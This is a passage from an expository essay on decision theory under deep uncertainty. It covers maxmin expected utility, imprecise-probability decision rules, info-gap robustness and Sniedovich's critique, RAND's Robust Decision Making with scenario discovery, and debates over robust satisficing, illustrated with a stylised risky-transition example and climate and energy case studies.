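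| P(E) | P(M) | P(R) | Go now succeeds | Prepare first succeeds | Lead of Prepare first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

*Prepare first* is more likely to succeed in every row. Both strategies succeed in E, so its lead is *P*(M) − *P*(R). Because M is at least twice as likely as R, the lead is at least a third of 1 − *P*(E). Since 1 − *P*(E) is at least 0.2, the lead is never below about 0.07.

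The overall ranges don't show this because the 0.87 for *Go now* and the 0.73 for *Prepare first* come from different distributions, and no committee member believes both figures.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince other people that it is right. In their model, this means the chosen option does at least as well as the alternative under every distribution in the set, as *Prepare first* does.

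### When the distributions favour different strategies

*Prepare first* loses its clear lead if the society cares about average scores, and not only about reaching the threshold of 50. Under the same four distributions, the averages are:

| Strategy | E 0.20, M 0.80, R 0 | E 0.20, M 0.53, R 0.27 | E 0.80, M 0.20, R 0 | E 0.80, M 0.13, R 0.07 | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Go now | 20 | 38.7 | 80 | 84.7 | 20 |
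| Prepare first | 72 | 56 | 78 | 74 | 56 |
| Stop | 30 | 27.3 | 30 | 29.3 | 27.3 |

*Prepare first* does better if E is unlikely, but *Go now* does better if E is very likely. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a foundation for one way to choose. Their rule rates each strategy *c* by its lowest expected score under any distribution *p* in the set *C*:

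choose the *c* with the highest value of min E*ₚ*[*w*(*c*, *s*)], taken over all *p* in *C*.

This worst-expectation rule selects *Prepare first*, whose lowest average is 56. Maximin selected *Stop* because it ranks strategies by their outcomes in the worst state, however unlikely that state is, whereas the worst-expectation rule ranks them by their averages under the worst believable distribution. The two rules would coincide if the society knew nothing about the probabilities, because every distribution would then be believable. If only one distribution were believable, the worst-expectation rule would maximise expected utility.

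Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, two of which are distinctive. The first weakens a requirement of expected utility theory, that mixing two options with the same third option, for instance by tossing a coin, never changes which of the two is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. Gilboa and colleagues explain why with two bets, one that wins in state 1 and one that wins in state 2. Someone with no information about the states may find the bets equally good. But tossing a coin to choose between them gives a known, even chance of winning in either state, whereas mixing a bet with itself leaves the odds unknown. The second axiom, uncertainty aversion, holds that such a coin toss is never worse than either of two equally good options.

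Many people seem to dislike unknown odds. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single distribution can explain both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The worst-expectation rule explains both, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

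The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the simpler explanation that people suspect whoever offers a bet of rigging it. In any case, a common habit isn't necessarily a good guide to policy.

The rule's drawback is its caution. Suppose someone offered the society a guaranteed score of 57 in place of *Prepare first*. Under the rule, the society would accept, because the average score for *Prepare first* is 56 under one distribution, even though it is as high as 78 under others. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is extreme if the set contains every distribution that hard evidence allows. In that case, the most pessimistic member of the committee determines each strategy's rating. One remedy they mention is to apply the rule to a smaller set, but then someone has to decide which distributions to leave out.

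### Rules that only discard options

A more modest approach is to discard clearly inferior strategies and choose among the rest by another method. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules of this kind, using bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Range of expected gain |
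|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

The weakest rule, interval dominance, discards an option only if its whole range lies below another option's range. It removes option 4, which averages at most 2.30, because option 5 always gives 2.35. A stricter rule, maximality, discards an option if one other option beats it under every distribution. It also removes option 6, because option 1 always beats it by at least 0.02.

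E-admissibility, the strictest of the three, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. Option 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, option 3 if it is between 40% and two thirds, and option 1 if it is above two thirds. Option 5 is never best, so E-admissibility removes it as well.

Yet the worst-expectation rule selects option 5, since no other option guarantees an average as high as 2.35. A supporter of E-admissibility can object that, whichever distribution is correct, some option is better than option 5. But the chooser doesn't know which option that is, and the certain gain protects against guessing wrong. This seems a reasonable motive for hedging, so requiring every acceptable strategy to be best under some distribution is probably too strict.

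Any option that interval dominance discards would also fail the stricter tests. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) therefore suggests applying interval dominance first when the list of options is long.

In the running example, all three rules discard *Stop*, which never averages more than 30, and keep both *Go now* and *Prepare first*. The society is then undecided between the two, which is different from thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, adding one point to every score of *Go now* would make it the winner, but here the extra point would not decide between them. If the society does nothing while undecided, it is in effect choosing *Stop*, which all three rules reject.

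An advantage of these rules, Troffaes notes, is that better information can only shorten the list. If research showed that the probability of E was at most 0.55, *Prepare first* would have the higher average under every remaining distribution. The worst-expectation rule always gives an answer, so it doesn't show whether the evidence was strong enough to support one.

### Inconsistency over time

People who use sets of probabilities may also abandon their own plans. Suppose a woman uses the worst-expectation rule on Ellsberg's urn and chooses the bet on "not red" over the bet on "not blue". Someone draws a marble and tells her only that it isn't yellow. Her bet now wins only if the marble is blue, and the chance of that could be zero. She wants to switch to the other bet, because it wins if the marble is red, which has a chance of at least 1/3.

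If the marble had been yellow, both bets would have won. So by switching whenever it isn't yellow, she ends up with the bet on "not blue" that she rejected at the start. She could avoid this by committing to the original plan. A society could likewise commit to a strategy for the whole transition, but its future leaders would have to carry out a plan that, by their own rule, they should drop.

New evidence can widen a set of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the probability of some unrelated claim is between 10% and 80%. A reliable witness says that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The probability of heads then goes from exactly 50% to between 10% and 80%. Critics see this effect, called dilation, as a reason not to use sets of probabilities. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise under a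 much broader class of theories, so the problem is not unique to sets of probabilities.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, and taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

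Anyone with a single probability for H would accept at least one of the bets, because A is attractive if the probability is below 60% and B is attractive if it is above 40%. But suppose the person's probability ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value could then be as low as −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. Someone who applies the worst-expectation rule to each bet separately refuses both, and so gives up the guaranteed $5 from accepting both. E-admissibility and maximality also permit this mistake.

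Elga considers avoiding the problem by using the middle of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. But it is odd for the evidence to justify an exact price if it is too thin to justify an exact probability.

One natural reply is to consider the two bets together. Under the worst-expectation rule, a plan to accept both is worth $5 and a plan to refuse both is worth nothing, so the person would accept both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, describes a forward-looking rule that gives the right answer in Elga's case, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to resolve.

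Bayesians therefore advise settling on one distribution, however rough, and maximising expected utility. This gives a definite answer, avoids such inconsistencies, and shows which disagreement matters. For example, if M were four times as likely as R, *Go now* would have the higher average only if the probability of E were above about 69%, so research could concentrate on whether E is that likely.

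The advice to settle on one distribution works better for a person than for a society. Even if each member settles on one, the society still has a set of distributions, and a compromise between them may be one that nobody believes. It therefore makes sense to check first whether one strategy is best under every distribution in the set. If so, as in the running example when strategies are ranked by probability of success, there is no need to argue about which distribution is right.

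### Info-gap robustness

Information-gap (info-gap) theory starts from a single best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a strategy fails. Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* defines a strategy's robustness without using probabilities.

Let *q* be the unknown quantity and *G*(*c*, *q*) the outcome of strategy *c* if *q* is the true value. Around the estimate, the analyst draws a series of wider and wider ranges, *Q*(*h*), each containing all the narrower ones. The number *h* measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate, and nobody needs to know how large it really is. With a success threshold *t*, the robustness of *c* is

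*ĥ*(*c*, *t*) = the largest *h* for which min *G*(*c*, *q*) ≥ *t*, taken over all *q* in *Q*(*h*).

A strategy's robustness is the largest error in the estimate that it can tolerate while still guaranteeing success. If the strategy fails even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero. The rule is to choose the strategy with the highest robustness.

Ben-Haim illustrates this with an animal that must gather enough food in a day to survive the night. Its present site reliably yields 1 unit of energy a day. Another site should yield 1.1 units, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a typical error of about 0.1. If the animal spends a fraction *x* of the day at the first site and the rest at the second, it expects to gather *x* + 1.1(1 − *x*) units. Its robustness, counted in typical errors, is

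[*x* + 1.1(1 − *x*) − *t*] / [0.1(1 − *x*)].

| Energy needed | Robustness if it moves after 10% of the day | Robustness if it moves after 40% of the day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Moving early has the higher expected yield, 1.09 units compared with 1.06. But if the animal needs only 0.9 units, moving later is more robust than moving early because it relies less on the doubtful site, and staying put all day is safest because it guarantees 1 unit. If the animal needs 1.05 units, moving early is more robust because the familiar site cannot supply enough. How much risk is wise depends on whether the safe option is good enough, as it does for the gambler who must reach a fixed target.

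A strategy's robustness falls or stays the same as the requirement rises. A strategy usually has no robustness for achieving the outcome that the best estimate predicts, because the slightest error in the wrong direction would make it fall short. Someone who chooses a plan for its predicted result should therefore ask how much worse a result would still be acceptable.

### When robustness tracks the probability of success

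Ben-Haim (2014), in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, identifies conditions under which ranking strategies by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success. Ben-Haim calls these results proxy theorems, because robustness stands in for probability. When the conditions hold, people can choose the strategy most likely to succeed without knowing the probability distribution. They still won't know how likely it is to succeed, since high robustness doesn't by itself mean a high probability of success.

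All three theorems require monotonicity, which means that the outcome depends on a single uncertain number and never changes direction as that number rises. Problems with several uncertainties can still meet this requirement, because the uncertainties can often be combined into one number. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a central bank is unsure how the public will form expectations about inflation and output. The two uncertainties combine into a single term that adds to future inflation, whatever interest rate the bank chooses.

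The easiest theorem to understand also assumes independence, meaning that the choice of strategy affects neither the true distribution of the uncertain number nor the ranges drawn around the estimate. The animal's choice of when to move meets this condition. If the animal needs 0.9 units, it survives when the second site yields at least 0.83 if it moves after 40% of the day, and at least 0.89 if it moves after 10%. Whenever moving early would succeed, moving later would too, so moving later is at least as likely to succeed under any distribution.

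Independence often fails in a risky transition because other people respond to the strategy. A rival may work faster if it sees a society hurrying, and then the distribution of the rival's speed depends on the strategy. It sometimes helps to treat the rival's disposition as the unknown instead, as with the states in the table.

Standardisation lets the distribution differ between strategies, provided that some change of scale makes it the same for all of them. The most common method is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The analyst must then measure the ranges on that scale too. For an investor trying to stay above a disaster level *d*, robustness becomes (*m* − *d*)/σ, the same ratio that Roy derived for "safety first" investment. In the earlier example, the ratio was 2 for the first portfolio and 3 for the second, which had a lower but steadier return. If both returns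 are normally distributed, the chances of a loss are about 2.3% and 0.1%, so robustness ranks the portfolios correctly.

But suppose the first portfolio's return is equally likely to take any value in a limited range, while the second's still follows a bell curve. If the first has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, its return always falls between about 1.3% and 18.7%. It can never make a loss, yet robustness still ranks it second. No common scale gives the right answer here unless the investor already knows a good deal about both distributions.

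Coherence is the most general condition. Given monotonicity and some technical assumptions, robustness and the probability of success rank two strategies the same way exactly when coherence holds. Suppose that high values of the unknown number are dangerous, so that each strategy fails above some critical value. Coherence then means that the strategy for which the number is more likely to stay below the critical value also has more room between that value and the top of its range. This must hold when *h* equals either strategy's robustness. Roughly, if a strategy changes the real uncertainty, the analyst's ranges must change to reflect this.

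A simplified version of one of Ben-Haim's examples shows what happens when they don't. Suppose a society must keep its losses to at most 1 and can take precautions at level 1 or level 2. Losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are the most common, with an average of 1 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 2. The chance of success is 63% at level 1 and 86% at level 2. But the analyst mistakenly thinks that stronger precautions make losses less predictable, and uses ranges from 0 to *h* at level 1 and from 0 to 2*h* at level 2. Robustness is then 1 at level 1 and only 0.5 at level 2, so the analyst recommends level 1, which is less likely to succeed. If the range at level 2 ran from 0 to *h*/2, its robustness would be 2 and the analyst would correctly recommend it.

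Ben-Haim argues that people can find coherent ranges by trial and error without knowing the distribution, because animals or firms with coherent ranges survive more often than others, even if they don't know why. That is plausible for foraging, which animals do every day. But a society can't use trial and error for a transition that happens only once, so it needs some other reason to believe that the conditions hold.

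### Sniedovich's objections

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap since 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he argues that info-gap is maximin under another name and examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate that may be badly wrong.

To show that info-gap is a form of maximin, Sniedovich treats *h* as part of the decision. In the animal's case, it would choose a number *h* and receive a payoff of *h* if it gathers enough food, or zero if it doesn't. Its worst payoff over the range *Q*(*h*) is *h* if the plan succeeds throughout the range, and zero otherwise. If the animal needs 0.9 units of food and moves after 40% of the day, its worst payoff rises with *h* up to 2.67 and then drops to zero. The maximin choice is therefore *h* = 2.67, which is the plan's robustness.

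Ben-Haim argued that info-gap cannot be a worst-case method because its ranges grow without limit, so a worse case always exists. Sniedovich replies that the worst case depends on whether the strategy meets the requirement, not on how far the ranges extend, so the worst that can happen is that the strategy fails to meet it.

Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin, and a maximin choice as info-gap, but maintains that the two methods can recommend different actions. Suppose the animal believes that its estimate is wrong by at most two typical errors, so the second site yields at least 0.9. Under ordinary maximin, it should move after 40% of the day, which guarantees 0.94 units, compared with 0.91 if it moves early. But if it needs 1.05 units to survive, neither guarantee is enough. Under info-gap, it should move early, because it then survives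 if the second site yields at least 1.06, while moving later requires 1.08.

Sniedovich's proof is correct, and it undermines Ben-Haim's description of info-gap as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. But the two methods require different information. An analyst using ordinary maximin must know how wrong the estimate could be, while one using info-gap must know what outcome is good enough. Someone who knows only one of these has a practical reason to prefer the method that uses it.

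The objection about the estimate is more serious. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 10. Strategy A succeeds if the true value is between 0 and 20, and strategy B succeeds if it is between 5 and 100. A is certain to succeed if the guess is off by no more than 10, but B only if it is off by no more than 5, so info-gap ranks A higher, although B succeeds over nearly five times as much of the range. Neither strategy's robustness would change if the upper limit rose to 1,000 and B succeeded all the way up to it. Sniedovich compares this to searching for treasure around Melbourne because of a rumour, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

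Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is meant to find out how wrong the estimate can be, so it doesn't assume the estimate is right. He adds that the method isn't confined to one small range, because the ranges usually expand without limit. The ranges do expand, but the calculation stops at the first failure, so the result doesn't reflect that B succeeds everywhere from 15 to 100. A defender could say that the truth is more likely to be near the best guess than far from it, but that is a judgment of probability, and Ben-Haim insists that the ranges don't indicate likelihood.

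The proxy theorems show when this limitation is harmless. In the animal's case, one plan succeeds whenever the other does, so neither looking further from the estimate nor changing the estimate could reverse their ranking. A different estimate would change both robustness figures, and at worst both plans would fail at the estimate and tie at zero. The ranking of strategies A and B has no such guarantee, because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails.

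The same problem arises in comparing *Go now* with *Prepare first*. Suppose the society's best guess is state E, where both succeed. *Prepare first* is more robust if the society's ranges expand to include M before R, and *Go now* is if they include R first. Info-gap has no rule for which state is nearer to E. The society could put M nearer because it thinks M is more likely than R, but it would then already know that *Prepare first* has the higher probability of success.

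## Testing strategies across many simulated futures

Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed from the 1990s onwards, tests strategies across as much of the range of possible futures as a computer can handle. Analysts run each strategy through a model thousands of times with different assumptions, then study the runs in which it fails. Info-gap works outward from a best guess and stops at the first failure, so it leaves the rest of the range untested.

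The method grew out of an argument about military simulations. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet on a two-month voyage to retake them. Sceptics of combat models at RAND challenged the modellers there to predict the course of the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined because they thought their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody could trust the predictions. In 1993, Steven Bankes answered that even a model nobody can validate shows what follows from each set of assumptions. A planner can therefore learn which assumptions would make a plan fail without knowing which of them are true.

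### From goals to a better plan

The people involved in the decision first agree on their goals, the actions available to them (the "levers"), the uncertainties, and a model that connects all three. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is.

In the running example, suppose the society replaces its three states with two uncertain numbers. The safety work will take 0 to 20 years, and the rival will be ready to act in 0 to 40 years. *Prepare first* fails if the rival is ready before the work is finished. The analysts spread 8,000 simulated futures evenly over these ranges and find that the plan fails in 2,000 of them.

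Next, they look for the conditions the failures share and use them to redesign the plan. Here the failures come from slow work and a fast rival, so the society might hire twice as many safety researchers. If that halved the time needed, the plan would fail in only 1,000 futures. The society can then test the new plan the same way and repeat the cycle. Researchers don't yet know under what conditions this process leads to the same plan regardless of which plan it started with.

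Redesigning a plan usually has drawbacks, which the analysts also need to show. Suppose the extra researchers lower the score by 10 points in every future. The society would then give up 10 points in each of the 6,000 futures where the original plan works, to succeed in 1,000 where it fails. People will disagree about whether this is worthwhile, but they can at least argue about the same figures.

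Analysts can use probabilities at this stage to show what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan. In the original table of scores, if state E has a probability of 50%, *Prepare first* has a higher average score than *Go now* as long as the probability of R is below about 19%. People who disagree about the exact probability of R may still agree that it is below 19%.

When there are many possible actions, analysts can also find the best plan for each future and look for actions that those plans share. Planners for the Colorado River basin computed the best set of water projects for each of many futures. The projects that appeared in most of these sets would be built first, and the others would depend on how conditions developed.

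### Finding the conditions for failure

When a model has only two uncertainties, analysts can see the pattern of failures on a graph. Models often have dozens, so analysts use an algorithm to search for simple descriptions of the failures, a step called scenario discovery. They often use the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

The algorithm starts with a "box" containing all the futures. It tries cutting a slice, often 5% of the futures, from the top or bottom of each uncertainty's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. In the example, the best first cut removes the 400 futures in which the rival takes more than 38 years. None of these are failures, so the proportion rises from 25% to 26.3%. The algorithm repeats this many times. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut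 does little harm.

Each cut leaves a smaller box, and the analyst chooses among them using two measures. Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that are in the box. These are some of the boxes an analyst might consider for *Prepare first*:

| Conditions that define the box | Futures in box | Failures in box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
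| Rival ready within 20 years | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Rival ready within 10 years | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 75% |
| Rival ready within 15 years, work takes over 5 | 2,250 | 1,750 | 78% | 88% |
| Rival ready within 10 years, work takes over 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The first box includes every failure, but half of its futures are successes, so it would be a poor warning. The last contains only failures but misses half of them. The third box is better than the second on both measures, but it adds a second condition to remember. Analysts usually prefer boxes with few conditions because they want a scenario that people can discuss. If one box misses many failures, the analyst can set its futures aside and search the rest for another box.

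No box describes these failures perfectly, because they depend on whether the work takes longer than the rival does. An analyst who spotted this could replace the two numbers with their difference and get 100% on both measures. Some versions of the method search for such combinations automatically, though the results can be hard to explain.

Even thousands of runs test only a small fraction of the futures a large model can produce. If each of 30 uncertainties could take only two values, there would be more than a billion combinations. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that sparse sampling can limit the statistical significance of the scenarios. Analysts can check for this by repeating the search on random subsets of the data. A condition that appears in only some of the repeats may be an accident of the sample.

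### Carbon taxes, subsidies or both

In an early application, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as taxing carbon. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone, unless the market has another fault that a subsidy can correct. For example, early users of a technology help later ones by bringing down its price and showing how well it works, but get no reward for doing so.

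The model contains many producers, each choosing among energy sources with high, medium and low emissions. Producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology partly by asking others who have used it, and its cost may fall as more producers adopt it.

The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain. Robalino and Lempert accepted only combinations of values that roughly reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also ruled out any in which a new technology went from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years, which would be faster than history suggests. A search algorithm found 1,611 acceptable combinations. All fitted the available data, but their projected emissions for the 21st century differed more than tenfold.

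All three strategies could change over time. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but dropped back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once the technology had half the market, or if the technology's share had not reached 20% after 15 years. The third strategy used both the tax and the subsidy.

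Testing every strategy against every combination of parameters would have taken too long, and the results would have been hard to interpret. So Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected the spread of low-emission technology. They chose four: how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from each other, how varied their preferences are, and how much they dislike risk. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth, then compared the strategies on a grid of values for these five, keeping the other parameters at their averages. They scored each strategy by its regret, measured in the total value of economic output from 1995 to 2045.

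The subsidy alone was never a good choice. The tax alone did best when costs hardly fell with use, producers learned little from each other and their preferences were similar. Combining the tax with a subsidy did better when preferences varied and either costs fell substantially or producers learned a lot from each other. Variety matters because it means some producers are nearly ready to switch. The subsidy persuades them to do so, and their experience then helps everyone else.

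Risk aversion had a less obvious effect. In one set of runs, the combination did better when producers disliked risk either very little or a lot, and the tax did better in between. Producers who don't mind risk will adopt the technology anyway, so the subsidy speeds up adoption cheaply. A few bad early experiences may put very cautious producers off for years, so the subsidy costs more but may be needed to start adoption.

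Robalino and Lempert then found that the combination would be the better choice if these wider benefits of early adoption had at least about one chance in three of being real. They thought the chance might well be that high, because costs would need to fall with use only about a sixth as strongly as they reportedly had for gas turbines, if producers were varied and cautious. But they admitted that their model of how producers learn from each other was almost certainly unrealistic.

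Finally, they tried to disprove their own conclusion by searching about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for more cases where the tax alone was better. They found some, including cases with no learning and cases where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, chance variation was too large to tell which strategy was better.

This search is a good safeguard, but it can only find exceptions that the model allows. In an earlier version, Robalino and Lempert made climate damage depend on each year's emissions, not on the carbon dioxide built up in the air, and the results were less favourable to the combination. Changing one equation could therefore affect the comparison in a way that varying the parameters would not have revealed.

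### Two futures for British nuclear power

A similar approach can show what determines whether a single technology expands. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) examines a large set of scenarios for Germany and Great Britain. In one group of British scenarios, nuclear power expands greatly, to as much as about 400 terawatt-hours, while in another there is little or none. The outcome depends on construction costs, financing, and competition from other technologies.

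An average of these scenarios would describe a moderate nuclear programme, which hardly any of them contain. The split is more useful to a government deciding whether to support new plants, because it can influence financing directly. The government would still need to weigh the cost of that support against other uses of the money.

In Germany, by contrast, coal disappears in nearly all the scenarios, because the law requires a phase-out by 2038. Coal recovers for a while around 2035 only in a small group of scenarios where gas is expensive, renewable and gas-fired plants are expensive to build, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is cheap. Someone examining these uncertainties one at a time could easily miss that combination.

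### Measures of robustness

Users of Robust Decision Making generally look for a strategy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures. This goal is hard to express as a number. Suppose the society goes back to its original table of scores and simulates 100 futures, of which 50 are in state E, 30 in M and 20 in R.

| Measure | Go now | Prepare first | Stop | Best strategy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
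| Share of futures scoring at least 50 | 70% | 80% | 0% | Prepare first |
| Average score | 64 | 63 | 28 | Go now |
| Worst score | 0 | 10 | 20 | Stop |
| Largest regret | 70 | 60 | 70 | Prepare first |
| Share with regret of 10 or less | 70% | 30% | 0% | Go now |
| Share with regret of 20 or less | 70% | 80% | 0% | Prepare first |

Each strategy is the most robust on at least one measure. The last two rows use the same measure, but changing what counts as a small regret changes which strategy is most robust. Analysts therefore need to agree on the measure with the decision-makers, preferably before anyone sees the results.

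Robustness measures also sometimes rank options differently in real planning problems. McPhail and colleagues found this in a 2018 paper in *Earth's Future*, which compared measures using the water supply of Adelaide in Australia, the operation of a lake in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine. They explained that measures differ in whether they use scores or regrets, which futures they count (all of them or only the worst, for instance), and how they combine the results. These differences matter little if one option is better in almost every future, but a lot if the options' ranking changes from one future to the next.

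*Go now* and *Prepare first* swap rankings in this way, and strategies for risky transitions probably often do, because caution works better in some futures and speed in others. But measures sometimes agree, as in the climate study by Rennels and colleagues, where minimizing the largest regret and minimizing the average regret gave the same date for zero emissions.

### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

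The rule most closely associated with the method is robust satisficing, which means choosing the strategy that gives a good enough outcome across the widest range of conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to it, and the first concerns the word "widest".

People who favour robustness point out that a plan may be best under someone's best guess and disastrous under other probability distributions that the evidence also allows. That seems a good reason not to rely on one guess, but some other rules also depend too much on a few distributions. The worst-expectation rule, for example, evaluates each strategy only under its most pessimistic distribution. Robust satisficing avoids this by favouring strategies that do well enough under most of the distributions. But to define "most", someone has to decide how much each distribution counts, and such weights look very much like probabilities.

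If the weights on the distributions are probabilities, the set reduces to a single distribution. Suppose a society is considering two distributions, one giving state R a probability of 10% and the other 40%. If it thinks each is equally likely to be right, it in effect believes that R has a probability of 25%. It could have used that figure from the start, so its uncertainty was not as deep as it said.

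Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that when the evidence is vague, the correct state of mind is the whole set of distributions rather than any single one. On this view, the weights measure how much of the set supports a strategy, not the chance that any member is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they note that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

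The answer also does not work when analysts count futures instead of distributions, which is the more common practice. Exactly one future will happen, so giving them all equal weight is hard to distinguish from treating them as equally likely. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their own measure of robustness gives the same results as Laplace's equal weighting if every acceptable outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. The share of futures that meet the threshold is therefore a probability of success, calculated as if every simulated future were equally likely.

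In the simulation, *Prepare first* failed in 25% of futures when the rival's date ranged from 0 to 40 years. If the analysts had allowed up to 80 years, it would have failed in only 12.5%. Their choice of range would have halved the failure rate without making the plan any safer.

Some results don't depend on that choice. *Prepare first* fails whenever the work takes longer than the rival does, whatever ranges the analysts use. The version with twice as many researchers succeeds in every future where the original does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever probabilities the analysts assign to the futures. Robust Decision Making is more reliable when it finds conditions for failure, or improvements of this kind, than when it ranks strategies by counting futures. When a ranking depends on the count, the analysts can recount the futures with different weights to see whether the ranking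 changes.

### Why good enough instead of best?

The second challenge is that robustness doesn't require satisficing. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, which chooses the strategy that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. This is also a kind of robustness, so a supporter of robust satisficing has to explain why "good enough" should replace "best".

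The economist Herbert Simon, who made the word "satisficing" popular, argued that someone who examines options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this doesn't justify robust satisficing, which compares options that are all known from the start.

The philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that people may knowingly choose less than the best, such as by accepting a good price for a house when they could get a higher one with no extra effort. Robust satisficing doesn't have to permit this. It can keep only the strategies that are robustly good enough and then apply another test to choose among them, such as discarding any that are dominated.

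In their own defence of robust satisficing, Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each distribution is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for its favourite strategy, as in most national elections. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

When voters can choose only their favourite, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins if there is only one version of it. But if there are two, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may divide evenly, and the tax then wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably accept the other too, so the combination would still win. This matters for policy because almost any strategy can be divided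 into slightly different versions, and the number listed is largely arbitrary.

The defence works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed when new options appear. Users of Robust Decision Making often measure success by regret, which can change when an option is added. Suppose the simulation in the running example contains 30 futures in state E, 40 in M and 30 in R, and a strategy passes if its regret is at most 10. *Go now* passes in 60 futures and *Prepare first* in 40. If an adviser then proposes *Attack*, which scores 100 in R, *Go now* no longer passes in R and its total falls to 30 futures. *Prepare first* becomes the winner, although nobody wants to attack. With a fixed threshold of 50, *Prepare first* passes in 70 futures and *Go now* in 60, whether or not *Attack* is on the list.

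Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defended using regret because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important to avoid the effect of irrelevant options. They add that regret is a poor way to define a catastrophe. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but in that case no choice would have any regret. A fixed threshold, however, doesn't take into account how far a strategy falls short, so it can still favour a desperate gamble over *Stop*.

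The election analogy shows that approval voting is better than voting for a favourite, but there are other methods, such as ranking all the candidates, which requires no standard for what is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to their defence. At least for existential catastrophe, there is an independent reason to have a threshold, because people care a great deal about which side of it they end up on.

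### Does the method improve decisions?

Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that whether their method leads to better decisions "must be empirically tested". A 2017 experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues examined how such tools affect people's choices. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, some using a tool that presented uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others using one that presented forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainties, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

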